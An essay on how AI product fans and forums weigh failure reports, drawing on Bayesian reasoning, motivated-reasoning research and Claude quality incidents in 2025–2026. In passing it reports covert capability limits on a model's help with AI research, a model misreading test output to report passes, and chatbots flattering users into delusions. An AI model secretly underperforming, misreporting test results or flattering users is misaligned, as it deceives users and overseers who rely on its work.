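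Whether people posted independently matters more than how many posts there are. Suppose each independent post is twice as likely to appear if the product has a fault as if it doesn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Two posts together have a ratio of 4, ten have a ratio of 1,024, and a hundred would settle the matter. But if one person runs all hundred accounts, the other ninety-nine posts follow from the first whether or not there is a fault. They each have a ratio of 1, so the hundred posts count as one. If that person would also have written the first post regardless, none of the posts is evidence of a fault.

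Even a small chance of coordination can greatly weaken the evidence from a group of accounts that all report the same fault. If each of ten particular accounts would complain with probability 0.4 if there were a fault and 0.1 if there weren't, and they are independent, ten complaints give a likelihood ratio of over a million. Adding a 1% chance that a single customer runs all ten reduces the ratio to about 4.1, barely more than the 4 that one complaint would give. Ten strangers are so unlikely to all complain that the single customer becomes the better explanation. On a forum with thousands of members, ten independent complaints are much less surprising, and readers can look for details that one operator would struggle to invent, such as logs from different machines. If honest users all began looking for a fault after reading the same viral post, their complaints are stronger evidence than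 a single report but weaker than the same number of independent ones.

People are bad at noticing this kind of repetition, and somewhat worse when they like what they hear. In *Motivated Mislearning* (2022), Bolte and Fan gave participants an IQ test and then two signals about whether they had scored in the top half. Each signal was right two times in three, but the second had an even chance of being a copy of the first. A participant who began with no idea of his score and saw two matching signals should have put the chance of a copy at about 64%, but participants generally put it too low. Those who got two flattering signals thought they were about 4 percentage points more likely to be independent than those who got two unflattering ones did. The difference disappeared when the signals were about a random draw of balls. Even in the IQ test, it was too small to make people's opinions of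 their own scores significantly lopsided, so a fan who mistakes repeated praise for independent praise is probably making a mostly ordinary error that his loyalty slightly worsens.

### Why opposite reactions don't prove bias

Several researchers have shown that a product's fans and critics can read the same report and end up disagreeing more, without either side reasoning badly.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, considered a consumer who follows Bayes' rule but isn't sure how good a news source is. He will think better of the source when its reports match what he already expected. In an invented example, suppose a technology site is equally likely to be careful, and right 90% of the time, or careless, and right half the time. It reports that a chatbot has a fault. A reader who was 90% sure that the chatbot was sound should then put the chance that the site is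 careful at 26%, while a reader who was 90% sure of the fault should put it at 62%.

Both readers have reasoned correctly, and they now disagree about the site, which they didn't before. But the report should also raise the first reader's belief in the fault from 10% to 21%, and the second's from 90% to 95%. The 21% already reflects the first reader's lower opinion of the site. If he then ignores the report because he thinks the site is careless, he has counted his good opinion of the chatbot twice.

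In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news firms slant their reports toward customers' prior beliefs in order to look accurate, even when this makes everyone worse off. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* adds that a firm may hold back evidence that contradicts its audience's beliefs even when the firm believes the evidence. A newsletter whose subscribers all admire one AI company would therefore have a reason to play down the company's failures, even if every subscriber were rational. The slant should be smaller where readers can check the claims themselves, which is easier for a chatbot's arithmetic than for a rare security failure.

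Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that the same evidence can move perfect reasoners' beliefs in opposite directions on the main question too. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice believes that Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob believes that Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is. This can happen only when the meaning of the evidence also depends on something besides the main question, in this case who is playing white, and the two people hold different beliefs about it.

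Jern and colleagues used this to reinterpret earlier studies that psychologists had taken as proof of bias. In one, Plous (1991) had supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that did not get out of control. Supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and opponents surer that it wasn't. Perhaps the supporters expected breakdowns even at safe plants and judged a plant by whether it contained them, while the opponents thought a safe plant wouldn't have any. Jern and colleagues claimed only that Plous's results couldn't rule out this reasoning, not that his participants had actually used it. Reports that an AI company's monitors caught its own model misbehaving could divide readers in the same way, with some concluding that the safeguards work and others that the model can't be trusted unsupervised.

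They also tested whether people polarise when they ought to. They asked 417 people to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases, two in each of two classes, and showed them how common each disease was. Participants then saw two contradictory test results. In one version, the tests pointed to the most common disease and the rarest, so a good reasoner would treat the rare result as an error and become more certain of the class they already favoured. In the control version, the tests named only the classes, so a good reasoner's certainty would not change. When the researchers reminded participants that both tests couldn't be right and asked which one was, 43% became more certain in the first version, compared with 22% in the control. Without the reminder, the most common response in the first version was to become less certain, which was wrong. The researchers called these results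 qualified support.

In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 with 314 people. They found that 44.8% grew more certain when they should have, compared with 30.5% in the control, though the average size of the shift hardly differed. A second study, of 1,206 people, added a motive. Some participants read that dealing with a problem in their home state would raise their own taxes by 5% if it had one type of cause. The threat made the problem feel more relevant to them but had no significant effect on how they revised their beliefs. Across both studies, people polarised less than ideal reasoners would have, apparently because they considered only a couple of possibilities at a time. But an imaginary tax is a weak motive compared with years of attachment to a product, so these results don't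 rule out motivated discounting among a product's fans.

These results cast doubt on much of the research on motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argued in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the standard designs in this research often undermine conclusions about cause. In a typical experiment, Democrats and Republicans read the same article, and each side trusts it more when it favours their party. But the two groups already hold different beliefs about the facts and about which sources are honest, and those beliefs alone could produce the result. Most of the experiments on loyal customers are open to the same objection, because the researchers compared people who already liked a company with people who didn't. The fund experiment in San Diego is less open to it, because the company was made up and no shopper had any experience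 of it.

Even a record of someone's opinion before and after a report isn't enough to show that his discounting was motivated. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that an observer would also need the correct likelihood ratio for the report, which nobody knows for most real news. They add that if a wish has affected only a person's prior, and he handles all later evidence properly, almost no experiment could detect its effect. If a user is confident in Claude partly because he has spent a year explaining away its mistakes, his response to the next complaint would look exactly like that of a user whose confidence came from good results.

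Not every kind of polarisation is consistent with Bayes' rule, however. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst relies on the martingale property: a person's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs he might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. In the example without a campaign, there is a 26% chance of a wave, which would raise belief in the fault to 31%, and a 74% chance of no wave, which should lower it to 2.7%. The average is 10%, the same as the starting belief. So a fan who can predict that next month's news will leave him more confident in the product, whatever the news is, violates this property. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that no difference in background beliefs or trust can remove the violation under the standard assumptions. Dorst would rather give up those assumptions than call people irrational, but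 a fan who defends himself with ordinary Bayesian reasoning has to keep them.

### Experiments that separate wishes from prior beliefs

One way to tell motivated discounting from reasonable doubt is to give people a message that shouldn't change their minds, whatever they believed beforehand, and see whether they trust it more when they like what it says. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) describes how to build such messages for almost any question with a numerical answer.

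One of his questions was about the rate of murder and manslaughter in the United States. It was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and participants had to estimate it for 2016. Republicans would presumably like the answer to be high and Democrats would like it to be low. Participants each gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher than their guess, or that it was lower. The message came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and participants had to estimate how likely it was to have come from True News.

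Since he had just declared both directions equally likely, neither message could reveal anything about its source. True News had, in his own view, a one-half chance of sending "greater than", and so did Fake News. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1. Thaler described motivated reasoning as an extra term in Bayes' rule, so that

odds after the message = odds before × likelihood ratio × effect of the wish.

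With a likelihood ratio of 1, any consistent difference in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages should come from the last term. Earlier researchers mostly gave people partly informative signals, and only some found that people learned more from good news. People generally respond too weakly to informative signals, which made a smaller bias hard to see.

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analysed the 987 people who passed his checks on attention and comprehension. Accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus. On nine political topics, they thought messages that favoured their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The standard error, a measure of how far chance might have moved the figure, was only 0.6 points. The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics individually, and it was larger among stronger partisans.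 People trusted messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the country, less than messages that favoured their party but more than those that didn't.

Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics. Someone who wants the murder rate to be high tends to guess too high. True News then reports that the answer is lower than his guess, and Fake News reports that it is higher, which he would rather hear.

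The bias was real but moderate. Average trust was about 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones, roughly the difference that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would make. If fans and detractors of a chatbot differed as much, the wave of complaints in the earlier example would bring a fan to about 27%, an impartial reader to 31% and a detractor to about 35%. Forum members might be more biased than Thaler's participants, because nobody pays them for accuracy and other fans are watching.

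Thaler checked whether the experiment's design could have produced the result. The gap was similar when the guess lay exactly midway between a person's own upper and lower bounds, which suggests that it didn't arise because participants misunderstood what kind of guess he wanted. When he let half of them guess again, they moved further in their party's favour. This suggests that they weren't just making a political statement, since their first guesses would already have contained it. He also repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results. The design can't separate how prone people are to bias from how strongly they want a particular answer, so a large gap among fans of a product could come from either.

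A more serious criticism is that nobody meets messages like these outside a laboratory. Little and Nunnari praise the design as especially sharp but say that such artificial signals make it less realistic. Their alternative uses ordinary political information and relies on another property of Bayes' rule, that people who end up with the same facts should reach the same belief whatever order the facts arrived in. If learning which side to favour makes people filter what they read next, their beliefs should be more one-sided when they learn it before reading the other facts.

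In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered real ballot proposals that had supporters in both parties. Some participants saw politicians' endorsements before reading a reason for or against the proposal, and others saw them after. Participants rated reasons that fitted their existing view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Older studies took this kind of result as bias, but the order made no difference to participants' final opinions. In the second study, participants had to argue for or against a proposal, and learned their side either before or after reading the information. Among those who learned it after, people who argued for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people who argued against. Among those who learned it before, the difference was nearly 12%.

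If the same holds for AI products, a fan who reads a failure report may weigh it fairly well until he has to defend the product. Someone who has already posted "works fine for me" would read the next complaint looking for ways to rebut it. The two studies concerned ballot proposals, about which few people have strong feelings, so they may understate how much party loyalty or devotion to a chatbot can bias even people who read without arguing.

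Thaler's method can also be used outside politics. In a second paper from 2020, Thaler used it to test whether people also interpret evidence in a way that favors believing life goes well for strangers. A researcher could ask users of ChatGPT and Claude to guess how many recorded incidents involve each company, and then see which corrections they trust. This would show whether loyalty distorts their judgment without having to establish which product is better.

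### Tests for a reader's own doubts

Comparing a reader's judgment with another judgment he has made helps reveal bias, but he can't discover it by asking himself whether he is biased. Thaler's participants showed no sign of expecting to distort anything, their bias didn't fade during the experiment, and they spent no longer on unwelcome messages than on welcome ones. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make people more biased. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs with what unbiased updating would have produced, and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to it.

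The most direct comparison is with a rival product. A Claude user who reads that Claude deleted a folder can ask whether he would accept the same post, with the same screenshots and from an equally new account, if it were about Gemini. He may reasonably start with different priors, because one product may have a worse record, but his likelihood ratio should be the same unless he can name a difference in the evidence. Imagining the swap is not very reliable, since he already knows which answer would make him look fair. He would do better to look up what he wrote the last time Gemini failed, or to have a friend remove the product's name from a report before he reads it. People who dislike Claude should make the same comparison before they accept a complaint about it.

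A reader can also check whether he is as suspicious of praise as he is of criticism, since a company can pay for praise as easily as a rival can pay for complaints. If he thinks there is a 90% chance that a campaign would produce any wave of complaints, and has no reason to think that companies behave better than their rivals, he should assume the same chance for a wave of enthusiastic posts. Its likelihood ratio would then also be about 1.07, and he should learn almost nothing from it. In practice he might check, for both kinds of post, how old the accounts are, whether the posts share phrases and whether their authors have anything to gain. If complaints are equally likely whether or not there is a fault, so is their absence, and a reader who ignores complaints for this reason can't treat silence as evidence that the product works.

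A reader can also write down what would convince him before the evidence arrives. People are poor judges of how they will react. In an experiment by Lilley and Wheaton (2024), some participants received a fact that bore on a political question and gave their opinion. Others said what they would think if the same fact were true, and claimed to be quite open-minded. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their views less when the fact was real, particularly when it was unwelcome.

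A user who doubts that a chatbot has got worse could state in advance that he will change his mind if its score on a fixed set of tasks drops by five points, or if the maker admits a fault. If the score then drops by six and he questions the tasks, other people can see that he has changed his standard. He may still have a good reason, such as an error in the scoring that nobody could have foreseen. He should then ask whether he would have looked for that error if the score had risen.

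## How user forums sort failure reports

Forum members who doubt a complaint can affect what other members see. They can downvote it, tell its author to write better prompts or, if they are moderators, remove it. Later readers may find the complaint with a low score and hostile replies, or not find it at all. A forum can therefore hide a true failure report even if no member is trying to suppress anything.

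### Early votes

A single early vote can change how popular a comment becomes. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Of 101,281 comments, they randomly gave 4,049 a false up-vote and 1,942 a false down-vote at the start, and left the rest alone. The next person to see a comment with the false up-vote was 32% more likely than usual to up-vote it, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, better writing can't explain the difference.

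The false down-votes had no lasting effect on average. Some readers added down-votes, but others up-voted the comment to correct a score they thought unfair. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two reactions cancelled out.

Someone who reports a failure on a fan forum can't count on this correction. Duncan Watts, who studied social influence at Microsoft Research, told MIT News that the people who reversed the down-votes were "friends" stepping in. A person who opens an account to report a deleted drive has no friends there to do the same. Readers also have to see a complaint before they can correct its score, and Reddit usually puts high-scoring comments first and collapses those with very low scores, so people have to click to read them. A few early down-votes from loyal members can therefore keep a complaint away from readers who would have disagreed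 with those votes.

Early up-votes on a complaint can also attract more. A post saying that Claude has got worse may reach a thousand points partly because its first few readers happened to be frustrated that day. Most people who vote for it won't have tested the claim, so its score is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent complaints would be.

Early votes may matter less on AI forums than these figures suggest. The researchers found herding in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those of IT, economics, fun or general news. A complaint about a chatbot seems to belong under IT, but members of a fan forum often argue about which company deserves support, which is closer to politics. Nobody has repeated the experiment with people voting on a product they identify with.

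### Popular threads and late checks

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, studied when people on Reddit start asking for evidence. They collected 865 threads posted between 1 January and 6 February 2026 on two forums about AI agents. Members of r/moltbook mostly speculated about what agents could do, while those of r/openclaw mostly discussed how to install and repair them. In each thread, they looked for the first comment with a sign of checking, such as a link, the word "proof" or the phrase "I checked". They compared the top quarter of threads by score with the rest.

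| Threads | Share with any check | Median wait for the first check | A quarter waited at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/moltbook, popular | 33.0% | 4.2 hours | 16.8 hours |
| r/moltbook, other | 16.1% | 20 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| r/openclaw, popular | 54.2% | under a minute | 4.0 hours |
| r/openclaw, other | 35.1% | under a minute | 5 minutes |

The waiting times cover only threads that were checked. Popular threads were more likely to be checked, but the check tended to come later. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that readers take a high score as a sign that somebody else has already checked. If they are right, thousands of people could read a popular failure report, or a popular boast, before anyone asks for the logs. A late request may not help those readers much, since in the studies Kunda reviewed, asking people to be accurate worked only if they were asked before they saw the evidence.

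The delay could also arise because popular threads last longer. In a thread that gets two comments and ends within an hour, any check must come within that hour, while a thread that stays active all day can get its first check at any point. The researchers did not adjust for this, and they describe their result as a pattern rather than proof that popularity delays checking.

The measure of checking is also rough. In r/openclaw, half of the threads with a check got it within about 18 seconds, which is too fast for a person to read a post and ask for evidence. Many of these "checks" were probably automatic messages containing a link, or links the poster had ready. A thread also counted as "popular" with a score of at least 6 in r/moltbook or 3 in r/openclaw, so the results may not apply to posts that reach thousands of points.

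### Rivals and moderators

Members of a product forum often define their loyalty against a rival. The marketing researchers Albert Muniz and Thomas O'Guinn called this oppositional brand loyalty in a 2001 study of brand communities among owners of Saab cars, Ford Broncos and Macintosh computers. A shared dislike of Microsoft helped hold Macintosh users together.

Complaints about Claude often end with the author saying they have switched to Codex, OpenAI's competing programming tool. A reader who thinks of Codex users as the other side may conclude that the author was never a real Claude user. But people leave products that stop working for them, so people with honest complaints would often mention switching too. A switch is therefore weak evidence that a complaint is dishonest, unless the account has also been promoting Codex for months.

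Moderators have more power than voters because they can remove a post however many people like it. They also write the rules about what belongs on the forum. For example, a rule that sends all complaints about quality to one long thread spares members from reading the same complaint repeatedly, but it also makes a sudden rise in complaints harder for casual visitors to notice.

In 2025 the moderators of r/accelerate, a forum for people who favour AI progress, announced that they had been quietly banning users whose delusions chatbots had encouraged. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that these users believed they had made an incredible discovery, or created or become a god. The moderators had banned over 100 and had seen more that month. One moderator put much of the blame on the technology, calling language models "ego-reinforcing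 glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery).

The bans were probably protective, since a forum of AI enthusiasts is a bad place for someone who thinks his chatbot is a god. But his posts were also evidence of harm. They showed when the delusion appeared, and some may have named the product or quoted what it wrote. After a ban, forum readers couldn't learn whether he had recovered or got worse. Because the moderators acted quietly, other members couldn't see until the announcement that such cases were becoming more common. Counting these posts would have underestimated how many people chatbots had harmed.

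The banned users weren't complaining about the chatbot, because they thought it had helped them achieve something extraordinary. People who like AI recognised the harm instead, and they had little reason to exaggerate it, which makes their announcement more believable. They weren't clinicians, though, and their count doesn't show how many of the banned users were ill before they used a chatbot. They also called the banned users "schizoposters", which is unlikely to encourage a worried member to describe a similar experience.

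### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Because Anthropic later published the causes of two waves of complaints about Claude, those complaints show how well forums sorted true reports from false ones. Both waves were mainly about failures of quality rather than safety, and most of the users harmed lost time or money.

The first wave came from three faults in the systems that run Claude. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them based on Anthropic's own postmortem.

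The first fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers changed how they spread requests among servers, which unexpectedly made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The second fault began on 25 August, when engineers misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude then occasionally produced text that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

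The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It disrupted the step that narrows down the candidates for Claude's next word, and it affected the smaller model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This doesn't mean that 30% of its answers were bad, and the 16% figure covers only one model during one hour. The system usually kept sending a user to the same server, so one programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague got none.

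Many loyal users who replied "works fine for me" were therefore telling the truth, but their experience was weak evidence against the fault. Suppose the routing fault was the only one, and that everyone it affected noticed. A randomly chosen user would report no trouble with probability 0.7 if the fault existed and 1 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.7, so one such report should lower a 50% belief in the fault only to 41%, while ten should lower it to about 3%. But people who reply to a complaint aren't randomly chosen, and a large forum could easily produce ten "works fine" replies while the fault was at its worst.

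The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* reports that some sceptics blamed "context rot", the tendency of a model's answers to get worse as a conversation grows longer. Others said that the complainers' own programs had become more complicated, so the same model would do worse on them. Both things happen, but neither easily explains why so many people began complaining in late August, just as the second and third faults appeared and the first became more common.

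A sceptic in August 2025 could also point to earlier complaints that seemed to be false alarms. In 2023 users had accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 dumber, and OpenAI denied making major changes to its models after release. Users made similar complaints about Claude in April and August 2024. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Alex Albert responded to the August complaints by saying that an investigation had found no widespread problem and that the model had not changed. Many people concluded that users had simply stopped being amazed and started noticing mistakes. This history made it reasonable to doubt the new complaints at first, but not to ignore them.

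Anthropic's tests also missed the 2025 faults, so a company's failure to find a fault in 2023 or 2024 is weaker evidence that there was none than it seemed at the time. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its test scores didn't reveal the trouble. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not sent them in as feedback.

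As far as anyone can tell, the complainers were wrong about the cause. Some thought Anthropic was throttling Claude, deliberately reducing the quality of its answers to save computing power. Others suspected that it had swapped in a compressed copy of the model. In *Model output quality* (2025), a running log of the incident, Anthropic denied on 9 September that it had degraded Claude because of demand. The details of the three faults support this, though they also come from Anthropic. Throttling to cope with demand should have followed the busy hours of the day, whereas these faults began on separate dates and affected different models and chips.

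The same log at first described the routing fault as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was true over the whole month, but a user who had spent 31 August struggling with Claude could reasonably see it as an understatement.

Some engineers at rival companies didn't show oppositional loyalty. After Anthropic published its postmortem, Clive Chan of OpenAI praised the people who had found the bugs, and Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wrote about how hard it is to run one model on three kinds of hardware. Unlike many fans and critics, they knew from their own work how such faults happen.

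### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

When complaints returned in 2026, the model itself was working properly. The trouble came from Claude Code, the program around it, and from other products that shared some of its software. Anthropic traced it to three changes:

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent |
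| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Reasoning effort controls how long Claude thinks before it answers. At the "high" setting, it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to "medium". In Anthropic's tests, medium had given slightly worse answers much faster. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default.

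The second change was meant to save money for people who returned to a session after more than an hour, by deleting Claude's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued working without the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. Anthropic believes this also made users reach their usage limits sooner.

The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in most final answers. After several weeks of testing showed no harm, Anthropic released it with a new model, Opus 4.7. Engineers later removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

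Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through its tests or its staff's own use of Claude Code. Many employees were using a different version from the public one. Two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Because each change affected different users at different times, the reports looked like the usual complaints about any product. For weeks, customers had better evidence that something was wrong than employees did, even though only employees could see the servers and the code.

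The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group. On 2 April she posted an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files on GitHub, where programmers report faults in the tool. The files included 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or editing a file. According to the technology site VentureBeat, she found that Claude had begun editing files before researching them properly, stopped work too early and more often repeated itself without making progress. She concluded that it could no longer do complex engineering.

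InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* judged that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely matched the causes Anthropic later confirmed. The dates match less well, because Laurenzo found that reasoning had already become much shallower in February, before the first of the three changes. The reasoning bug appeared only a week before she posted, and the instruction to write less came two weeks after her post. She also said she had seen the problem with effort set to maximum, and if so, the lower default can't explain it.

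Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that part of Laurenzo's evidence had a simpler explanation. In February Anthropic had stopped displaying Claude's reasoning to most users, so the saved files no longer contained it, and an analysis of them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. But he acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had also started that month to decide for itself how long to think, a feature called adaptive thinking. Laurenzo was probably right that Claude was doing worse work for her, but the published evidence doesn't establish why.

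### What each side got wrong

Users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, discussed the audit in a thread titled *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, which reached 1,309 points. Several experienced users wrote that they hadn't noticed any problems. They divided work into small steps, made Claude research and plan before it edited, and reviewed each result. One of them pointed out that these habits would counteract exactly the faults Laurenzo described, which could explain why this user hadn't seen them.

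The advice to write better prompts therefore helped users work around the problem but explained its cause poorly. Careful users whose methods compensate for a fault are badly placed to say that it doesn't exist. Forums tend to give these users a lot of authority, which they deserve on most questions about how to use the product.

Another sceptic cited an independent website that tests Claude Code regularly and had found no problem. He told the complainers to build their own tracker if they were so sure. The site's results were better evidence than anyone's impressions, but an automated test that runs each task straight through can't trigger the reasoning bug, because it never leaves a session idle for an hour.

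A third sceptic suggested that Laurenzo's team had used dozens of agents to write so much code so quickly that nothing could maintain it. Others noticed that she had used Claude to write the report on its own decline. These were sensible reasons to check her work, but not to think that the other complainers were mistaken, since most of them had no connection with her code.

Some users had doubted themselves. One thought he was losing his mind, and another had assumed that his expectations had risen or that he was giving Claude bad information. Few could check, because, according to Laurenzo, Claude Code deleted its session files after 20 days by default. One man who had records found that he was swearing at Claude 2.1 times as often per message as before. He wrote, "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has," and the swearing rate alone could not show which.

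Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) gave the technical name for the second possibility, habituation, in which people get used to something that once felt magical and begin to notice its flaws. It also reported that the analyst Patrick Moorhead had asked Claude about the dispute, and Claude answered that Anthropic had reduced the default depth of thinking but that the most extreme stories of secret sabotage went too far. This was a week before the postmortem, and the answer was closer to the truth than much of what either side was posting.

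Anthropic's early replies made it harder for users to trust their own observations. Nolan writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, said that both the Claude Code team and its enthusiastic supporters had made people question the quality of their own work. Some users had cancelled their subscriptions by the time Anthropic published a postmortem on 23 April. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted by LeadDev, welcomed the postmortem but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

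Users who complained also made mistakes, and votes and reposts spread some of them widely. On 12 April the account BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and from second place to tenth, on its test of how often models make things up. It called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model, gamers' slang for deliberately weakening it. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from thirty. On the six tasks common to both versions, the score had dropped only from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. Many people who shared the ranking as proof were right that something had gone wrong with Claude Code, but the ranking wasn't evidence of it.

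People also disagreed widely about how much worse Claude had become. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The largest drop Anthropic reported for any of the three changes was 3%, for one instruction on one test. The two figures measure different things, so they needn't conflict, but neither measures how much worse an ordinary user's own work had become. Kennedy also warned that novices might not notice the flaws and would put seriously defective code into use. A loss of quality can become a safety failure in this way, though he was describing a risk, not an accident that had happened.

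The most common accusation was again that Anthropic had secretly throttled Claude to save computing power. Laurenzo herself wrote that the company varied Claude's thinking according to load and hid the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Users had some grounds for suspicion. On 26 March Anthropic had tightened usage limits at busy times, explicitly to manage demand, and it expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Nolan also reported a series of outages in her first article on the complaints. She added that an OpenAI executive, who had an obvious stake in the matter, had claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic denied degrading its models to cope with demand, and nobody has proved that it did.

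Whether Anthropic made Claude "worse on purpose" depends partly on what the phrase means. The company deliberately lowered the default effort, knowing that answers would be slightly worse. Cherny said it told users about this in a list of updates and in a message inside the program. Users who said the company had made Claude think less were right. The official reasons were to make Claude faster and to use fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes. Both also save computing power, and an outsider can't tell how much that saving influenced the decision.

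Later events made Anthropic's general assurances less convincing. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a paragraph in a 319-page document disclosed that the model would give weaker help with some work on building advanced AI systems, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and agreed to make them visible the day after the release. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that invisible limits could be narrower and quicker to introduce, and apologised for choosing them.

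This doesn't show that Anthropic throttled Claude in 2025 or in the spring of 2026. The limits had a different purpose, and the company had disclosed them, though in a place where few users would look. But in April it had written that it never intentionally degraded its models, and two months later it did so for one kind of request. A Claude user who had dismissed the idea of hidden limits on the grounds that Anthropic would never impose them now has less reason to rely on that argument.

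Some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic criticized the Fable limits. This fits the earlier prediction that people who admire a company for its principles will react strongly when it seems to break them, particularly after an admission. But this is only one case, and many of the other critics had never supported the company.

### Which reports helped

Anthropic credited some users with helping it find the faults. In 2025 it thanked people for detailed reports, and in 2026 it thanked those who had used the feedback command in Claude Code or posted "specific, reproducible examples online". With a reproducible report, an engineer can make the failure happen again and then change one thing at a time until it stops.

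An exchange on Hacker News shows how specific reports can help diagnose a failure. Cherny, posting as bcherny, read five session transcripts that a user had submitted. The user had set effort to high, so the new default wasn't to blame. Claude had done no reasoning before it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, but it was correct where it had reasoned at length. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some steps, and suggested turning it off. One user then said that this had made a huge difference, while another still got poor answers and sent in more transcripts. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking among the three causes, so the transcripts seem to have narrowed the search but not established the cause.

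The number of complaints was useful in the case of the change in default effort. The program was doing what Anthropic intended, so there was no bug to reproduce. The company needed to know whether users preferred speed or intelligence, and it restored the higher setting after hearing from more of them. A post that said only "Claude feels dumber" was almost useless for finding the reasoning bug, but it was some evidence of which default users preferred.

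A forum's scores don't reliably identify the reports that engineers can use. Laurenzo's specific audit became popular, helped by her job at a well-known company, but so did BridgeMind's misleading comparison. In early September 2026, the Hacker News user de6u99er started another thread, *Is it just me, or has Claude Opus gotten worse recently?*, and the familiar arguments returned. Some users suspected that Anthropic weakened old models to sell new ones. Another said that Claude was working better than ever for him, and that his own conflicting instructions had caused a decline he once saw.

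In one precise reply, a user wrote that when Opus 4.8 ran a set of tests, it searched the results for the word "PASS" and so missed four failed tests. One other person said he was seeing the same behaviour. An engineer could easily check the claim, but few people are likely to have read it, because the thread had only 12 points.

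## Users attached to a chatbot

Some users become emotionally attached to a chatbot, as they might to a friend or partner. They are usually attached to a particular model or character, which can set them against the company that makes it, as in the #keep4o protest. Someone attached to GPT-4o would readily believe that its replacement was worse, but might doubt a report that GPT-4o had endangered someone, because OpenAI could use the report to justify removing the model.

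Attached users can also experience a safety measure as the harm. In 2023 Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion, removed its erotic features. *Me and My Bot* (2026) reports that many users felt this as a loss and that the company reversed course. In Reddit posts that *Technically Love* (2026) analysed, people said tighter filters and new models had damaged their existing relationships with chatbots. Many recommended rival apps with looser rules, which someone loyal to the company would be unlikely to do.

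### GPT-4o from launch to retirement

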